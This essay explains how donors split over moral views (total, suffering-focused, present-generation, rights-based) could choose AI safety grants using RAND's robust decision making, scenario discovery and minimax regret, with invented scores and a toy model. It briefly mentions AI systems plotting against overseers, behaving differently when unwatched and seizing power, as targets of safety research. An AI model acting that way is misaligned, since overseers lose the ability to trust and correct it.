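# Choosing AI safety interventions that hold up across rival moral views

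## The choice, the moral views and what "holding up" means

AI safety is research and policy work to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse of today's systems or loss of human control over later ones. Private donors fund much of this work and must choose among very different projects, such as detecting deception in AI models, drafting laws, and studying whether the models themselves can suffer. The choice depends partly on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how likely an AI system is to seize power. It also depends on what makes a future good or bad, which more data will not do much to settle. Analysts at the American research institute RAND and elsewhere have developed methods for making decisions when people disagree about both the facts and the goals, and these methods may also work for AI safety.

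Suppose a foundation has $10 million to give and three proposals, each of which would use all of it. A laboratory wants to build tests that catch AI systems plotting against their overseers. A research group wants to work out how AI systems acting for rival governments could avoid threatening and fighting one another. A team of lawyers wants to campaign for rules that keep any company or head of state from commanding a powerful AI workforce alone.

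Even if the trustees accept the same forecasts of what each grant would do, they still disagree about how bad an empty future would be, in which humanity dies out and nothing that can feel takes its place. The chair thinks it would be an immense catastrophe, mostly because so many good lives would never be lived. The treasurer regrets the deaths but thinks a future containing torture could be far worse. The secretary mourns the eight billion people who die and gives almost no weight to the unborn. The fourth trustee cares about who took the risk and what right they had to take it. So the chair leans towards funding the laboratory, the treasurer towards the study of conflict and the fourth trustee towards the new rules, and better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement.

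The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a process a little like this one to recommend grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve evaluators advised the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn in 2025, with six in a main track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track. The round recommended $34.33 million in grants. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, the freedom evaluators recommended $1,561,000, the main track $46,000 and the fairness evaluators nothing. For the Centre for the Governance of AI, the fairness evaluators recommended $318,000, the freedom evaluators $7,000 and the main track nothing. These gaps probably overstate the moral disagreement, because evaluators also differ over facts, a zero may only mean that an evaluator expected colleagues to fund the group, and the fund warns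 that its evaluators often strayed outside their tracks. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains that it uses separate tracks because a search for consensus tends to leave out a value that one political camp champions, even if everyone would gain from it.

### Four moral views

On the total view, the more happiness minus suffering there is across all time, the better, so a large good future counts enormously. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a polemic against this view, Dan Hendrycks argues that if AI systems can feel pleasure, and can get more of it from the same resources than humans can, the view implies that a universe full of contented machines and empty of people could be better than one in which people survive. He concedes that some holders of the view would shy away from this. He also describes a compromise by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which the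 machines get 99.99% of all resources and humans the rest. In a related charge, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) calls effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good that has shaped much of AI safety, "too open to handing the future to AI". None of the other three views treats the happiness of new machines as making up for the loss of everyone alive.

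People who hold the suffering-focused view prioritise preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, over creating happiness. As DiGiovanni explains in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, some think that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of agony, while others only give suffering more weight, so that a large enough good can still outweigh it. A related position, the Asymmetry, is that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. The stricter versions of the suffering-focused view imply that a lifeless universe left behind by a hostile AI could be a better outcome than a thriving interstellar civilisation in which a small share of digital minds live in torment. The other three views rank these outcomes the other way round.

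On the present-generation view, what matters is how well life goes for people who exist now or will exist anyway, and creating new happy people adds little or nothing. Surprisingly, this view implies that a very dangerous form of AI may be worth building soon. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ageing. Suppose a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,000 with a friendly one. If launching it kills everyone with probability p, the launch offers 1,000 × (1 − p) expected years, which is more than 40 whenever p is below 96%. In the paper's simplest model, the limit is 97%. Fuller models, in which safety improves with time and extra years count for less, still often favour accepting a high risk.

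In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend this stance as the correct one, though it might be one part of a more plausible mixture. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still finds the case for acceleration abhorrent. Concern for living people does not always favour haste. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports doing more to prevent AI disasters, even without appealing to the far future.

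The rights-based view holds that duties, rights and fairness limit what anyone may do, however large the total benefit. Even if Bostrom's surgery has good odds, the patient is everyone on Earth, and most of them have not consented. A rights-based trustee can therefore accept every number in the argument and still deny that a few company heads are entitled to take the risk. On the other three views, the lack of consent matters only through its effects, such as unrest or bad decisions, so good enough odds would excuse it.

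### Two kinds of catastrophe and six kinds of work

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half put the chance that AI causes extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or higher. Defining the risk by what happens to humans already favours moral views that put humans first. According to the AI Frontiers essay, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life, including machines, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans. If happy AI systems outlived us, that would be the worst possible outcome for humans but a very small loss for intelligent life.

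An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond what Earth has seen. That history includes farming, which was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to the figures DiGiovanni uses. The suffering could be a by-product, for instance if a civilisation ran its economy on digital minds that suffer. It could also come from deliberate cruelty or revenge, or from natural processes that nobody bothers to stop. Painless extinction is an existential risk but not an s-risk, while an economy of suffering digital minds with humans firmly in charge is an s-risk but not an existential risk.

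The candidates for funding fall into six groups:

- Takeover prevention is work meant to stop AI systems from seizing control from humans, including most alignment research (the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend). Example: testing whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching.
- Conflict reduction is work meant to stop AI systems, or those who deploy them, from fighting or threatening one another. Example: designing AI negotiators that can make credible promises.
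- Safeguards against worst cases are meant to keep a failure from turning into an s-risk. Example: checking that a small error in an AI system's goals could not produce torment instead of mere uselessness.
- Curbs on concentrated power are meant to keep a few people from using AI to dominate the rest. Example: a law that requires several officials to approve any order to a military AI system.
- AI welfare is work on whether AI systems can be harmed, and on how to avoid harming them. Example: studying whether a model's reports of distress track anything inside it.
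- Pacing AI development means coordinating to slow it down. Example: an agreement among the leading laboratories to delay their next models together.

Some of these have prominent backers with quite different fears. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill others, which is a reason to fund curbs on power. He also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced AI.

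### A split that already steers research

This kind of disagreement has divided researchers for years. People in AI safety mostly study loss of control and catastrophe, while people in AI ethics mostly study discrimination, accountability and harm that AI does now. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

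Co-authorship alone cannot show that moral differences cause the gap, since people also write with colleagues who share their training and department. But one of the two complaints that Roytburg and Miller describe is clearly about moral priority. Critics of AI safety argue that focusing on speculative disasters takes talent and money away from helping people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups, and so delays justice for them. Someone with a rights-based view could accept the safety researchers' forecasts and still make this complaint. The opposing complaint, that ethicists' demands are too vague for engineers to implement, is about practicality and would remain even if both sides fully agreed on morality.

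*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a struggle between the two camps over scarce attention and funding, and compares 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Management by algorithm at work and automated decisions that people cannot appeal came up almost only in the ethics papers, while self-improving AI and colluding AI agents came up almost only in the safety papers. Both camps worked on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. That overlap is encouraging for anyone looking for work that several moral views support, but two camps can study the same topic without agreeing on what it is worth. An ethicist may want a model to explain itself so that a rejected applicant can appeal, while a safety researcher may want this so that an engineer can tell whether the model is scheming. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh both served as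 fairness evaluators in Tallinn's 2025 round, so they also helped to decide which work from the two camps got money.

Two camps are too few to describe the AI safety debate, and four moral views are also a simplification. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) identifies a range of competing ideologies.

### Not knowing and not agreeing

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is right. Deep uncertainty is broader. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders "do not know or cannot agree on" how a system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. The trustees agree on every forecast, but their problem still counts as deep uncertainty because they disagree about how to value the outcomes. The DMDU Society, the professional association for this kind of analysis, likewise includes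 disagreement over which consequences to consider and how much each matters. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, trace the point about values back to work from 2003.

A definition does not prove that the methods work well in such a case. Planners who argue over a reservoir usually want water to be both cheap and reliable, and disagree about how to balance the two, but the chair and the treasurer may disagree about whether an outcome is good or bad.

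RAND's phrase also covers two different situations. In the first, one donor is torn between moral views and can weigh each by how likely it is to be right. This is difficult because the result can depend heavily on the rule for combining the views. Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, held one set of moral credences and facts fixed and changed only that rule. Depending on the rule, at least three quarters of the money went to a single cause, which could be global health, animal welfare or preventing global catastrophes. In the second situation, four trustees are each sure of their own view. Unlike the donor, they have no single set of credences to start from, and an average of their opinions may be a position that none of them holds.

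### Three meanings of "holds up"

When people say that a project holds up across moral views, they may mean that it is harmful on none of them, close to the best available on each, or good enough on most and possibly bad on the rest. The invented scores below show how much the choice of project depends on which meaning is used. They run from −10 to 10, where 0 means no better or worse than leaving the money unspent.

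| Grant | Total | Suffering-focused | Present-generation | Rights-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover prevention | 9 | −6 | 8 | 7 |
| Conflict reduction | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Curbs on concentrated power | 6 | −1 | 5 | 8 |

The negative scores reflect two guesses that a suffering-focused trustee might make. One is that keeping humans in control also keeps open some vast futures with a lot of suffering in them. The other is that spreading power out leaves more parties able to fight.

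Each of the three meanings of "holding up" favors a different grant. If it means doing no harm on any view, only conflict reduction qualifies, though it is mediocre on three of them. Minimax regret, the rule of picking the option whose largest shortfall from the best is smallest, favors curbs on power. Their largest shortfall is 5 points, on the suffering-focused view, compared with 7 for conflict reduction and 10 for takeover prevention. If "holding up" means being good enough on the most views, with a score of at least 7 counting as good enough, takeover prevention wins because it scores that high on three views and neither of the other grants does so on more than one.

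Each meaning has a weakness. The "harmful on no view" test can rule grants out but can't determine which of the remaining ones to fund, since leaving the money in the bank also passes. The "good enough on most" test depends on where the bar is set. If the bar drops from 7 to 2, conflict reduction passes on all four views. Comparing a shortfall of 5 on the suffering-focused view with one of 7 on the total view requires a common scale, which the other two meanings do not need.

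A dispute over the word "robust" comes from much the same ambiguity. DiGiovanni suggests that reducing s-risks may be an especially robust cause, because severe suffering is bad under most moral views, while the views differ on what is good. But a trustee with the total view can agree that severe suffering is bad and still think the money would do far more good elsewhere. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that moral uncertainty favours preventing extinction, since survivors can go on thinking about ethics and act on what they learn. DiGiovanni replies that people tend to have lost control of the future in s-risk scenarios too, so the wish to keep options open is also a reason to prevent s-risks.

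Which meaning to prefer depends partly on whether one person is choosing or several. Under "harmful on none", any one view is enough to rule out a grant. This makes some sense for a board that has to stay together, because no trustee then has to watch the foundation's money work against her convictions. A single donor who thinks the suffering-focused view has a 2% chance of being right has much less reason to let it block a grant. "Good enough on most" is more of a problem for a board. A single donor who goes against a view she half believes gives no colleague grounds for complaint, but a trustee outvoted by the other three may reasonably ask why she should stay.

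## Robust decision making: testing options against many futures and many values

Robust decision making (RDM), a method from RAND, suits people who, like the trustees, lack reliable forecasts and shared values. Analysts simulate how each option would turn out in thousands of different futures, score the results by several sets of values, and look for options that do acceptably in most cases. Where an option fails, they work out why and try to repair it.

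*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out the method for policies whose effects last for decades. It defines a robust strategy as one that performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and when judged by the different value systems of the people involved.

### The case for the method

Most policy analysis begins with a prediction. Analysts agree on a model, assign probabilities to what they do not know, choose a measure of success and calculate the best option. Lempert and colleagues think this approach breaks down over long periods, partly because long-range predictions are poor. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 prominent commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission and another expected three hours to be a long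 day's work, but nobody at the time could have known which to believe.

An "optimal" policy also has a political problem, because it depends on many assumptions and anyone who dislikes the policy can dismiss it by rejecting one of them. RDM analysts look for weaknesses themselves. They propose a strategy, use a computer to search for plausible futures in which it fails, and trust it more each time the search finds none. People are bad at doing this in their heads. Lempert and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who reported that mental simulations generally contain no more than three key variables and six steps.

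Lempert has since made the case more urgently. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he argues that some transformation of society is now inevitable and is sure to surprise experts, so advice based on predictions can undermine trust in experts. In a magazine essay of the same year, *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, he urges experts to stop asking what will happen and help find policies that lead to good outcomes whatever happens. His chapter *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) adds that seeking predictions can be dangerous when people disagree about what the problem is.

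The main appeal of robust decision making for a board split over values is that its members need not agree on their reasons. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, describes a process that begins by acknowledging a wide range of ethical views. Analysts then identify which combinations of views most affect the ranking of the options, and look for actions that hold up across many of them. Two trustees could, for example, back the same grant for incompatible reasons.

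Lempert and colleagues write in their 2003 book that their method cannot prove that one strategy always beats another. Analysts can only compare strategies over a large, well-chosen sample of futures, and a future that nobody thought to include may still overturn the result.

### From options to simulated futures

Analysts begin an RDM study by sorting what people know and dispute under four headings, abbreviated XLRM. The table shows how Lempert and colleagues filled them in for a study of economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, and how the foundation might fill them in for its $10 million.

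| | Meaning | The 2003 study | The foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: exogenous uncertainties | What the deciders cannot control | Growth rates, how fragile nature is, how later generations will react | How likely AI systems are to seize power, whether they can suffer |
| L: levers | What the deciders can do | A pollution tax and, later on, near-term emissions targets | The grants |
| R: relationships | How actions and uncertainties lead to outcomes | A small computer model of economy, population and environment | A model of how each grant changes the odds |
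| M: measures | How to score an outcome | Four indices of human progress | One scorecard for each moral view |

Values enter the analysis through the measures. All four of the 2003 indices track how fast incomes and lifespans improve. Two cover only the rich countries and two cover the whole world, and one of each pair also counts damage to the environment. To show the scale, Lempert and colleagues applied the worldwide index that excludes the environment to the twentieth century, which scored 2.1%. The decades of the Depression and the Second World War scored less than 1%. Losing one percentage point is therefore like living through the 1930s and 1940s for a hundred years.

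The four indices differ on whether to count poor countries or nature, which is a real moral question. But longer lives and higher incomes score well on all four, and a dead planet scores very badly. So the 2003 study shows that analysts can use several sets of values in one analysis, but not that the method works for values as far apart as the chair's and the treasurer's. The study also used RAND experts as stand-ins for real opponents.

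The 2003 model, adapted from an existing one named Wonderland, had 43 uncertain inputs. One was a pollution threshold beyond which the environment starts to deteriorate. Nobody in the simulated world can see this threshold until pollution has crossed it. For one comparison, Lempert and colleagues fixed two of the inputs and chose 5,000 combinations of the other 41. They used a Latin hypercube, a sampling plan that divides each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once, so the runs cover each range evenly. They then simulated five strategies in all 5,000 futures.

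Analysts aim for a varied set of futures, even if some are implausible. They can discard an implausible case if it turns out to matter, but they can't learn from a case they left out. Lempert and colleagues considered using International Futures, a much more detailed simulation of 162 countries, and decided against it. Its equations assume that markets and prices keep working for the whole century, so no run can end in social collapse, and analysts can't use it to find out which policies would prevent one.

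The two most interesting of the five strategies were "No Increase", under which emissions may not grow in the near term, and "Safety Valve", which sets a target but lets governments relax it if it proves too expensive. In most of the 5,000 simulated futures, Safety Valve had lower regret, meaning that it fell less far short of the best available strategy. But No Increase had the smallest worst-case regret of all five, because Safety Valve occasionally allowed an environmental catastrophe that a firmer policy would have prevented. Which of the two is more robust depends on whether "robust" means having lower regret in most futures or the smallest regret in the worst case, and the simulations don't settle which meaning to use.

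No fixed policy had held up across futures and measures, so Lempert and colleagues moved to targets that respond to events, and then to targets with an escape clause, as in Safety Valve. They argue that robust strategies are often adaptive in this way. But the success of Safety Valve depended more on how fragile nature is and on the values and abilities of future decision makers, whereas the success of No Increase depended mostly on economic unknowns, such as the cost of cleaner technology. The foundation would face the same trade-off if it made a small grant now with a review in two years. A bad guess today would matter less, but the result would depend more on the judgement of whoever sits on the board by then.

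### Finding the conditions for failure

To use the results of thousands of simulation runs, a board needs to know what the bad ones have in common. Scenario discovery searches the results for the conditions under which an option fails. Analysts hold the option fixed, mark every run in which it misses some threshold, and look for a short rule that separates the marked runs from the rest. For the laboratory's grant, the rule might be "it does harm if surviving futures often turn out terrible and suffering counts for much more than happiness".

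The usual tool is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains every run, where a "box" is a list of ranges, one for each input. It then tries trimming a thin slice from the top or bottom of each input's range in turn. According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for exploring transport models, PRIM keeps whichever trimmed box most increases the concentration of marked runs, then repeats from there until it reaches a stopping rule. The method is called "patient" because the slices are thin. A greedy search that halved the data each time would run out of data after a few bad cuts.

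Coverage and density measure how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the widely used EMA Workbench software library, uses 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. With slices of 10%, the first box that PRIM finds holds 45 runs, all of them of interest. Its density is therefore 100%, but its coverage is only 51%, so an analyst who stopped there would miss the other 44 runs of interest.

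That box also restricts six inputs at once, which is a lot for a board to keep in mind. The teaching notes *Scenario discovery* list ease of interpretation as a third goal, describe it as highly subjective, and explain that the three goals often compete. An analyst who favours a grant can exploit this by reporting a narrow box with high density, which makes the grant appear to fail only under rare and peculiar conditions. A board should therefore ask for the coverage as well.

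### A toy model

The following model is small enough to work through by hand, and all its numbers are invented. Humanity comes through the arrival of advanced AI with chance s. Of the futures in which it does, a share p are terrible and the rest are good. If it does not come through, the future is empty. Score a good future as 1, an empty one as 0 and a terrible one as −w, where w is the weight of suffering against happiness. Somebody who sets w at 5 thinks it would take five good futures to make up for one terrible one. The expected value is then

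V = s[(1 − p) − wp].

Suppose a grant raises s without changing p. It does good as long as the bracket is positive, which requires w to be below (1 − p)/p, the odds of a good future against a terrible one, given survival. These odds are 9 at p = 0.1 and 99 at p = 0.01. Anyone whose w is higher than the odds should regard the grant as harmful, even though it works as intended.

So the trustees, who will never agree on the right value of w, only have to say whether they think it is above or below 9. When Lempert and colleagues use probabilities at all, they suggest treating them in the same way, by bringing them in late in the analysis and asking how different they would have to be to change the conclusion.

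In terms of absolute chances, the same value is V = g − wt, where g = s(1 − p) is the chance of a good future and t = sp is the chance of a terrible one. A grant that changes these chances by Δg and Δt changes the value by Δg − wΔt. For somebody who sets w at zero, only Δg matters. As w grows, Δt comes to outweigh Δg. Therefore a grant is good for every w if it raises the absolute chance of a good future and does not raise the absolute chance of a terrible one. If it raises both, it does harm for every w above some level.

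The word "absolute" matters because a project can make survival likelier and surviving futures better on average, yet still raise the overall chance of a terrible future. Suppose a project raises s from 0.8 to 0.95 and lowers p from 0.10 to 0.09. The chance of a terrible future rises from 8% to 8.55%, because the increase in s outweighs the decrease in p. Anyone with a w above about 26 should oppose the project.

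The table compares three grants from a starting point of s = 0.8 and p = 0.1. One goes entirely to survival and raises s to 0.9. Another goes entirely to safeguards and lowers p to 0.05. The third splits the money and gets half of each effect. The last four columns give the change in value, in hundredths of a good future.

| Grant | Chance of good future | Chance of terrible future | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 9 | w = 20 |
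|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival | 81% | 9% | 9 | 8 | 0 | −11 |
| Safeguards | 76% | 4% | 4 | 8 | 40 | 84 |
| Split | 79% | 6% | 7 | 8 | 21 | 39 |

An RDM analyst would call the split grant a redesign. The analyst sees that the survival grant fails for large w because of the extra terrible futures, and adds something that removes them. The split grant does good at every w, but at w = 0 it achieves about a quarter less than the survival grant would, and at w = 20 less than half of what the safeguards would. Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on the invented effects, especially the assumption that half the money buys half the benefit. If safeguards need a full team before they achieve anything, splitting the grant may waste half of it.

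Scenario discovery also works on this model. Suppose the analysts do not know p and nobody agrees on w, so they sample p evenly between 0 and 0.2 and w evenly between 0 and 20. The survival grant does harm in about 44% of the runs. The box "p above 0.1 and w above 9" covers 62% of these failures, and the grant does harm in every run inside it. The looser box "p above 0.05 and w above 6" covers 96% of the failures, but the grant does no harm in about a fifth of the runs inside it. Neither box fits the failures exactly, because the true boundary is a curve. Both still show the board that the danger requires both a fact (high p) and a value (high w).

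The 44% depends on the range of w that the analysts chose to sample, so it is not a probability. If they sample w up to 100 instead of 20, the grant does harm in 81% of the runs, although nothing about the world or ethics has changed. Evidence usually limits the range of physical inputs, but nobody can look up the highest reasonable value of w, and on the strictest suffering-focused views there is no highest value.

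The model also leaves out much of what the trustees care about. It scores an empty future at zero, which ignores the deaths of eight billion people. If D is the badness of those deaths, the survival grant does good for w up to (1 − p + D)/p. If the deaths are as bad as a good future is good, D is 1, and at p = 0.1 the limit rises from 9 to 19. On the present-generation view, D is almost all that matters. On the rights-based view, the main question is who imposed the risk on whom, which the model leaves out because it contains only outcomes.

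The views also disagree about which futures are good and which are terrible. Hendrycks's universe of contented machines may be good on the total view and a catastrophe on the present-generation view. The trustees would then have different values of g for the same forecast, and a grant could pass the test for one trustee and fail it for another. They can solve this problem by running the test separately for each view, with that view's own list of good and terrible futures. A grant that passes every time is good on every view, but fewer grants will pass.

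### Three worldviews beside a lake

Lempert later tried giving each party to a dispute its own analysis. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) uses the lake model, a standard exercise in which a town makes money from activities that pollute a nearby lake. If pollution passes a critical level, the lake deteriorates. The paper's version has three kinds of people, taken from cultural theory, a branch of anthropology. Egalitarians think nature is fragile, individualists think it is resilient, and hierarchists think it is safe within limits that experts can manage.

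These groups differ about facts as well as goals, so Lempert and Turner solved the problem three times, once for each worldview, using that worldview's beliefs about the lake and its idea of success. Then they judged each group's solutions from the standpoint of the other two. They present the results in a "utopia-dystopia matrix". One entry shows how the egalitarians' policy does if the egalitarians are right, and another shows how the same policy does if the lake behaves as the individualists expect. They use the matrix as a starting point for redesign, hoping to find adaptive policies that each group could accept on its own terms, without a shared description of the problem.

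For the foundation, this would improve on the 2003 indices because no trustee would have to express her goals in somebody else's units. But each worldview combines factual beliefs with values. The individualists may reject an egalitarian policy because they care less about the lake or because they think it is harder to damage, and these reasons call for different responses. More data might settle how easily the lake is damaged. An analyst could separate facts from values by pairing every moral view with every set of factual beliefs. Four moral views and three sets of beliefs about AI would make twelve analyses, which would show the board whether a grant fails because of a forecast or a moral conviction.

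In a follow-up study, *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023) replaced the three worldviews with 49 value profiles. Each profile rates wealth, protecting nature, novelty and obedience to rules as low, medium or high. Wealth and nature count as opposites, so they cannot both be high or both be low, which leaves seven of the nine possible pairs. The same restriction applies to novelty and rules, so there are seven times seven, or 49, profiles. A scoring table turns each profile into goals for the lake. The most important outcomes for each profile become constraints that a policy must satisfy, and the less important ones become targets to improve as far as possible.

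All the profiles that favoured fixed pollution limits did badly economically, and none of those that favoured adaptive rules did. Schönwandt and colleagues trace this pattern to their own set-up, so it is weaker evidence for adaptive rules than it seems. In their formulas, a high regard for nature pushes a profile towards fixed limits and also lowers the critical pollution level of its lake. That lower critical level, rather than the fixed limits, probably explains the poor economic results. An AI study could easily make the same mistake, for example by assuming that everyone with a suffering-focused view also expects terrible futures to be common.

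Schönwandt and colleagues also tried to reproduce the original three worldviews and got different results. Lempert and Turner had found a range of good policies for the egalitarians, but the new runs produced only one. Total economic output ranged from 380 to 500, compared with 350 to 530 before. Among the hierarchists' policies, two ways of adjusting the pollution limit swapped in relative importance. The model parameters were the same, so Schönwandt and colleagues attribute the differences to a different optimisation program and an unknown random seed. If they are right, the recommendations depended partly on which program and seed were used.

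Too little computing time may have made this worse. The search ran for 10,000 iterations per profile, although trial runs on a few profiles had suggested that it needed at least 20,000 and would converge fully only at about 80,000. Some of the "best" policies are therefore probably not the best. The study shows that the favourite policies of the 49 profiles lie far apart, but it leaves the step that would matter most to a divided board, the search for one policy that suits all of them, to later work. If 49 sets of values already strain the computing budget for a system as simple as a lake with one town, a detailed model of AI development would have to include far fewer.

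### Real people

None of these studies used the method with people who had something to lose. *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 2021), a commentary on the lake study, describes a case that did involve such people, though without the computer tools. A small Italian town debated for three years what to do about landslides. In 43 interviews, researchers found three competing stories. In the first, people had built too much on the mountain and should turn to parks and trails. In the second, heavier rain called for concrete barriers. In the third, money was short, and moving the few homes in the most dangerous places might be cheapest.

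Residents in the process chose the story closest to their own opinion and rewrote it until it fitted. Each group then designed its preferred plan with its own technical experts, and finally the groups negotiated a compromise. Linnerooth-Bayer thinks the utopia-dystopia matrix could have helped in the negotiation. She also approves of solving the problem separately for each worldview, because it lets people stay loyal to their allies. In her experience, participants who change their minds during meetings typically change them back at their own organisations, so a compromise that leaves everyone's convictions alone is more likely to last.

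That matters for the trustees too. A treasurer whom the others talk into the total view may regret it when she has to explain the grant to the people who put her on the board. But Linnerooth-Bayer worries that such sophisticated tools may exclude ordinary participants. Trustees who cannot follow the model have to trust whoever built it, and that person has chosen the range of w, the list of terrible futures and the threshold for failure, which are much of what is at issue in a dispute about values.

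### How far anyone has applied this to AI

AI policy has only begun to borrow from these methods. The researcher Max Reddel has proposed using simulation models and decision making under deep uncertainty for AI governance. In 2025, RAND looked for "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking under several different national AI strategies, and a few papers from 2026 apply related ideas to planning for AI crises. This work mostly varies the facts and the strategies, to test which policies would still work if AI advanced faster than expected or a rival country changed course. It largely takes for granted what a good outcome would be.

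As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the full RDM method to AI safety work with rival moral views as the measures. Such a study would simulate takeover prevention, conflict reduction and AI welfare work across thousands of futures, score every run by each view, search for the conditions under which each kind of work fails, and redesign it. Claims that some kind of AI safety work is "robust" across moral views therefore rest on argument, sometimes with a small model like the one above, rather than on the kind of stress test RDM was built for.

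The R in XLRM, the model linking actions to outcomes, would be the hardest part to supply. Reservoir planners can check a model against decades of rainfall, but there is no record of past AI takeovers to check against. Lempert and colleagues would reply that the model need not predict anything, as long as it can produce a wide enough range of plausible futures. This is a fair answer, but it means that what the model leaves out can decide the result. If the model has no way for AI systems to suffer, money for AI welfare achieves nothing in any of the runs, whatever the moral view. Conflict reduction also achieves nothing if the model contains only one AI system, because there is no other system for it to fight.

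An analyst could bring in the rights-based view as a constraint, like those in the 49-profile study. Any strategy that exposes people to a serious risk without giving them a say would be disqualified, rather than just losing points for lack of consent, and the other three views would rank the rest. The fourth trustee might accept that, but the chair might not, since it gives one moral view a veto before the simulations start.

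## Minimax regret across moral views: a worked example and its weak points

Robust decision making leaves a board with a short list of trade-offs, and minimax regret is one rule for choosing among them. Analysts normally calculate regrets across possible futures, but the trustees disagree only about values, so here the calculation is across moral views.

### The rule in figures

Let S(a, v) be the score of grant a by moral view v. The regret of grant a by that view is

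R(a, v) = max S(b, v) − S(a, v),

where the maximum is over every grant b on the list. The rule finds each grant's largest regret on any view, then picks the grant for which this figure is smallest. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a lecture for engineering students, describes regret as what a decision maker leaves on the table.

The table below uses new invented scores and leaves out the rights-based view, which is hard to score. The last column shows each option's average score, weighted by a lone donor's credences of 0.5 in the total view, 0.2 in the suffering-focused view and 0.3 in the present-generation view. Philosophers call choosing the option with the highest average "maximising expected choiceworthiness".

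| Grant | Total | Suffering-focused | Present-generation | Largest regret | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover prevention | 100 | −20 | 90 | 120 | 73 |
| Conflict reduction | 60 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 59 |
| Worst-case safeguards | 30 | 100 | 10 | 80 | 38 |

Takeover prevention is the best grant on two views, so its regret there is zero. But on the suffering-focused view it scores 120 points less than the safeguards. Conflict reduction is never more than 40 points below the best grant on any view, so it is the choice under minimax regret. The donor who averages across the views would fund takeover prevention instead.

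The two rules give different answers because one uses only a grant's worst view and the other averages over all of them. Using regrets rather than scores makes no difference. If the donor averages the regrets, she gets 24, 38 and 59, which puts the grants in the same order, with the same gaps, as averaging the scores.

Conflict reduction wins without being the best grant on any view. Doss-Gollin relays a warning from the water engineers Matalas and Fiering that a design yielding 2 in every scenario does well on worst-case tests although it is never the best choice. A board that uses minimax regret should therefore expect to fund work that no trustee would have picked alone. That may be a fair compromise for four people who have to share one budget.

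### The problem of a common scale

The board has to compare the two views' units to say that a shortfall of 120 on the suffering-focused view is worse than one of 40 on the total view, but the views don't provide a way to convert between them. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) explains that a theory that ranks every option and every gamble determines how large one difference is relative to another on that theory. But multiplying all of a theory's scores by a positive number, or adding a number to all of them, doesn't change its verdicts.

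Adding the same number to every score under one view leaves the regrets unchanged, because the best score rises by as much as the others. Multiplying the scores can change which intervention wins. If the chair writes her total-view scores as 1,000, 600 and 300, the largest regrets become 120 for takeover prevention, 400 for conflict reduction and 700 for the safeguards. Takeover prevention now wins, even though none of the chair's views have changed.

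She may even have a good reason for the larger numbers. The total and present-generation views largely agree about people alive today, so one life saved now looks like a natural common unit. On the total view, the loss from a catastrophe also includes all the lives that would have come later. Measured in lives saved now, the total view's stakes could be far more than ten times those of the present-generation view.

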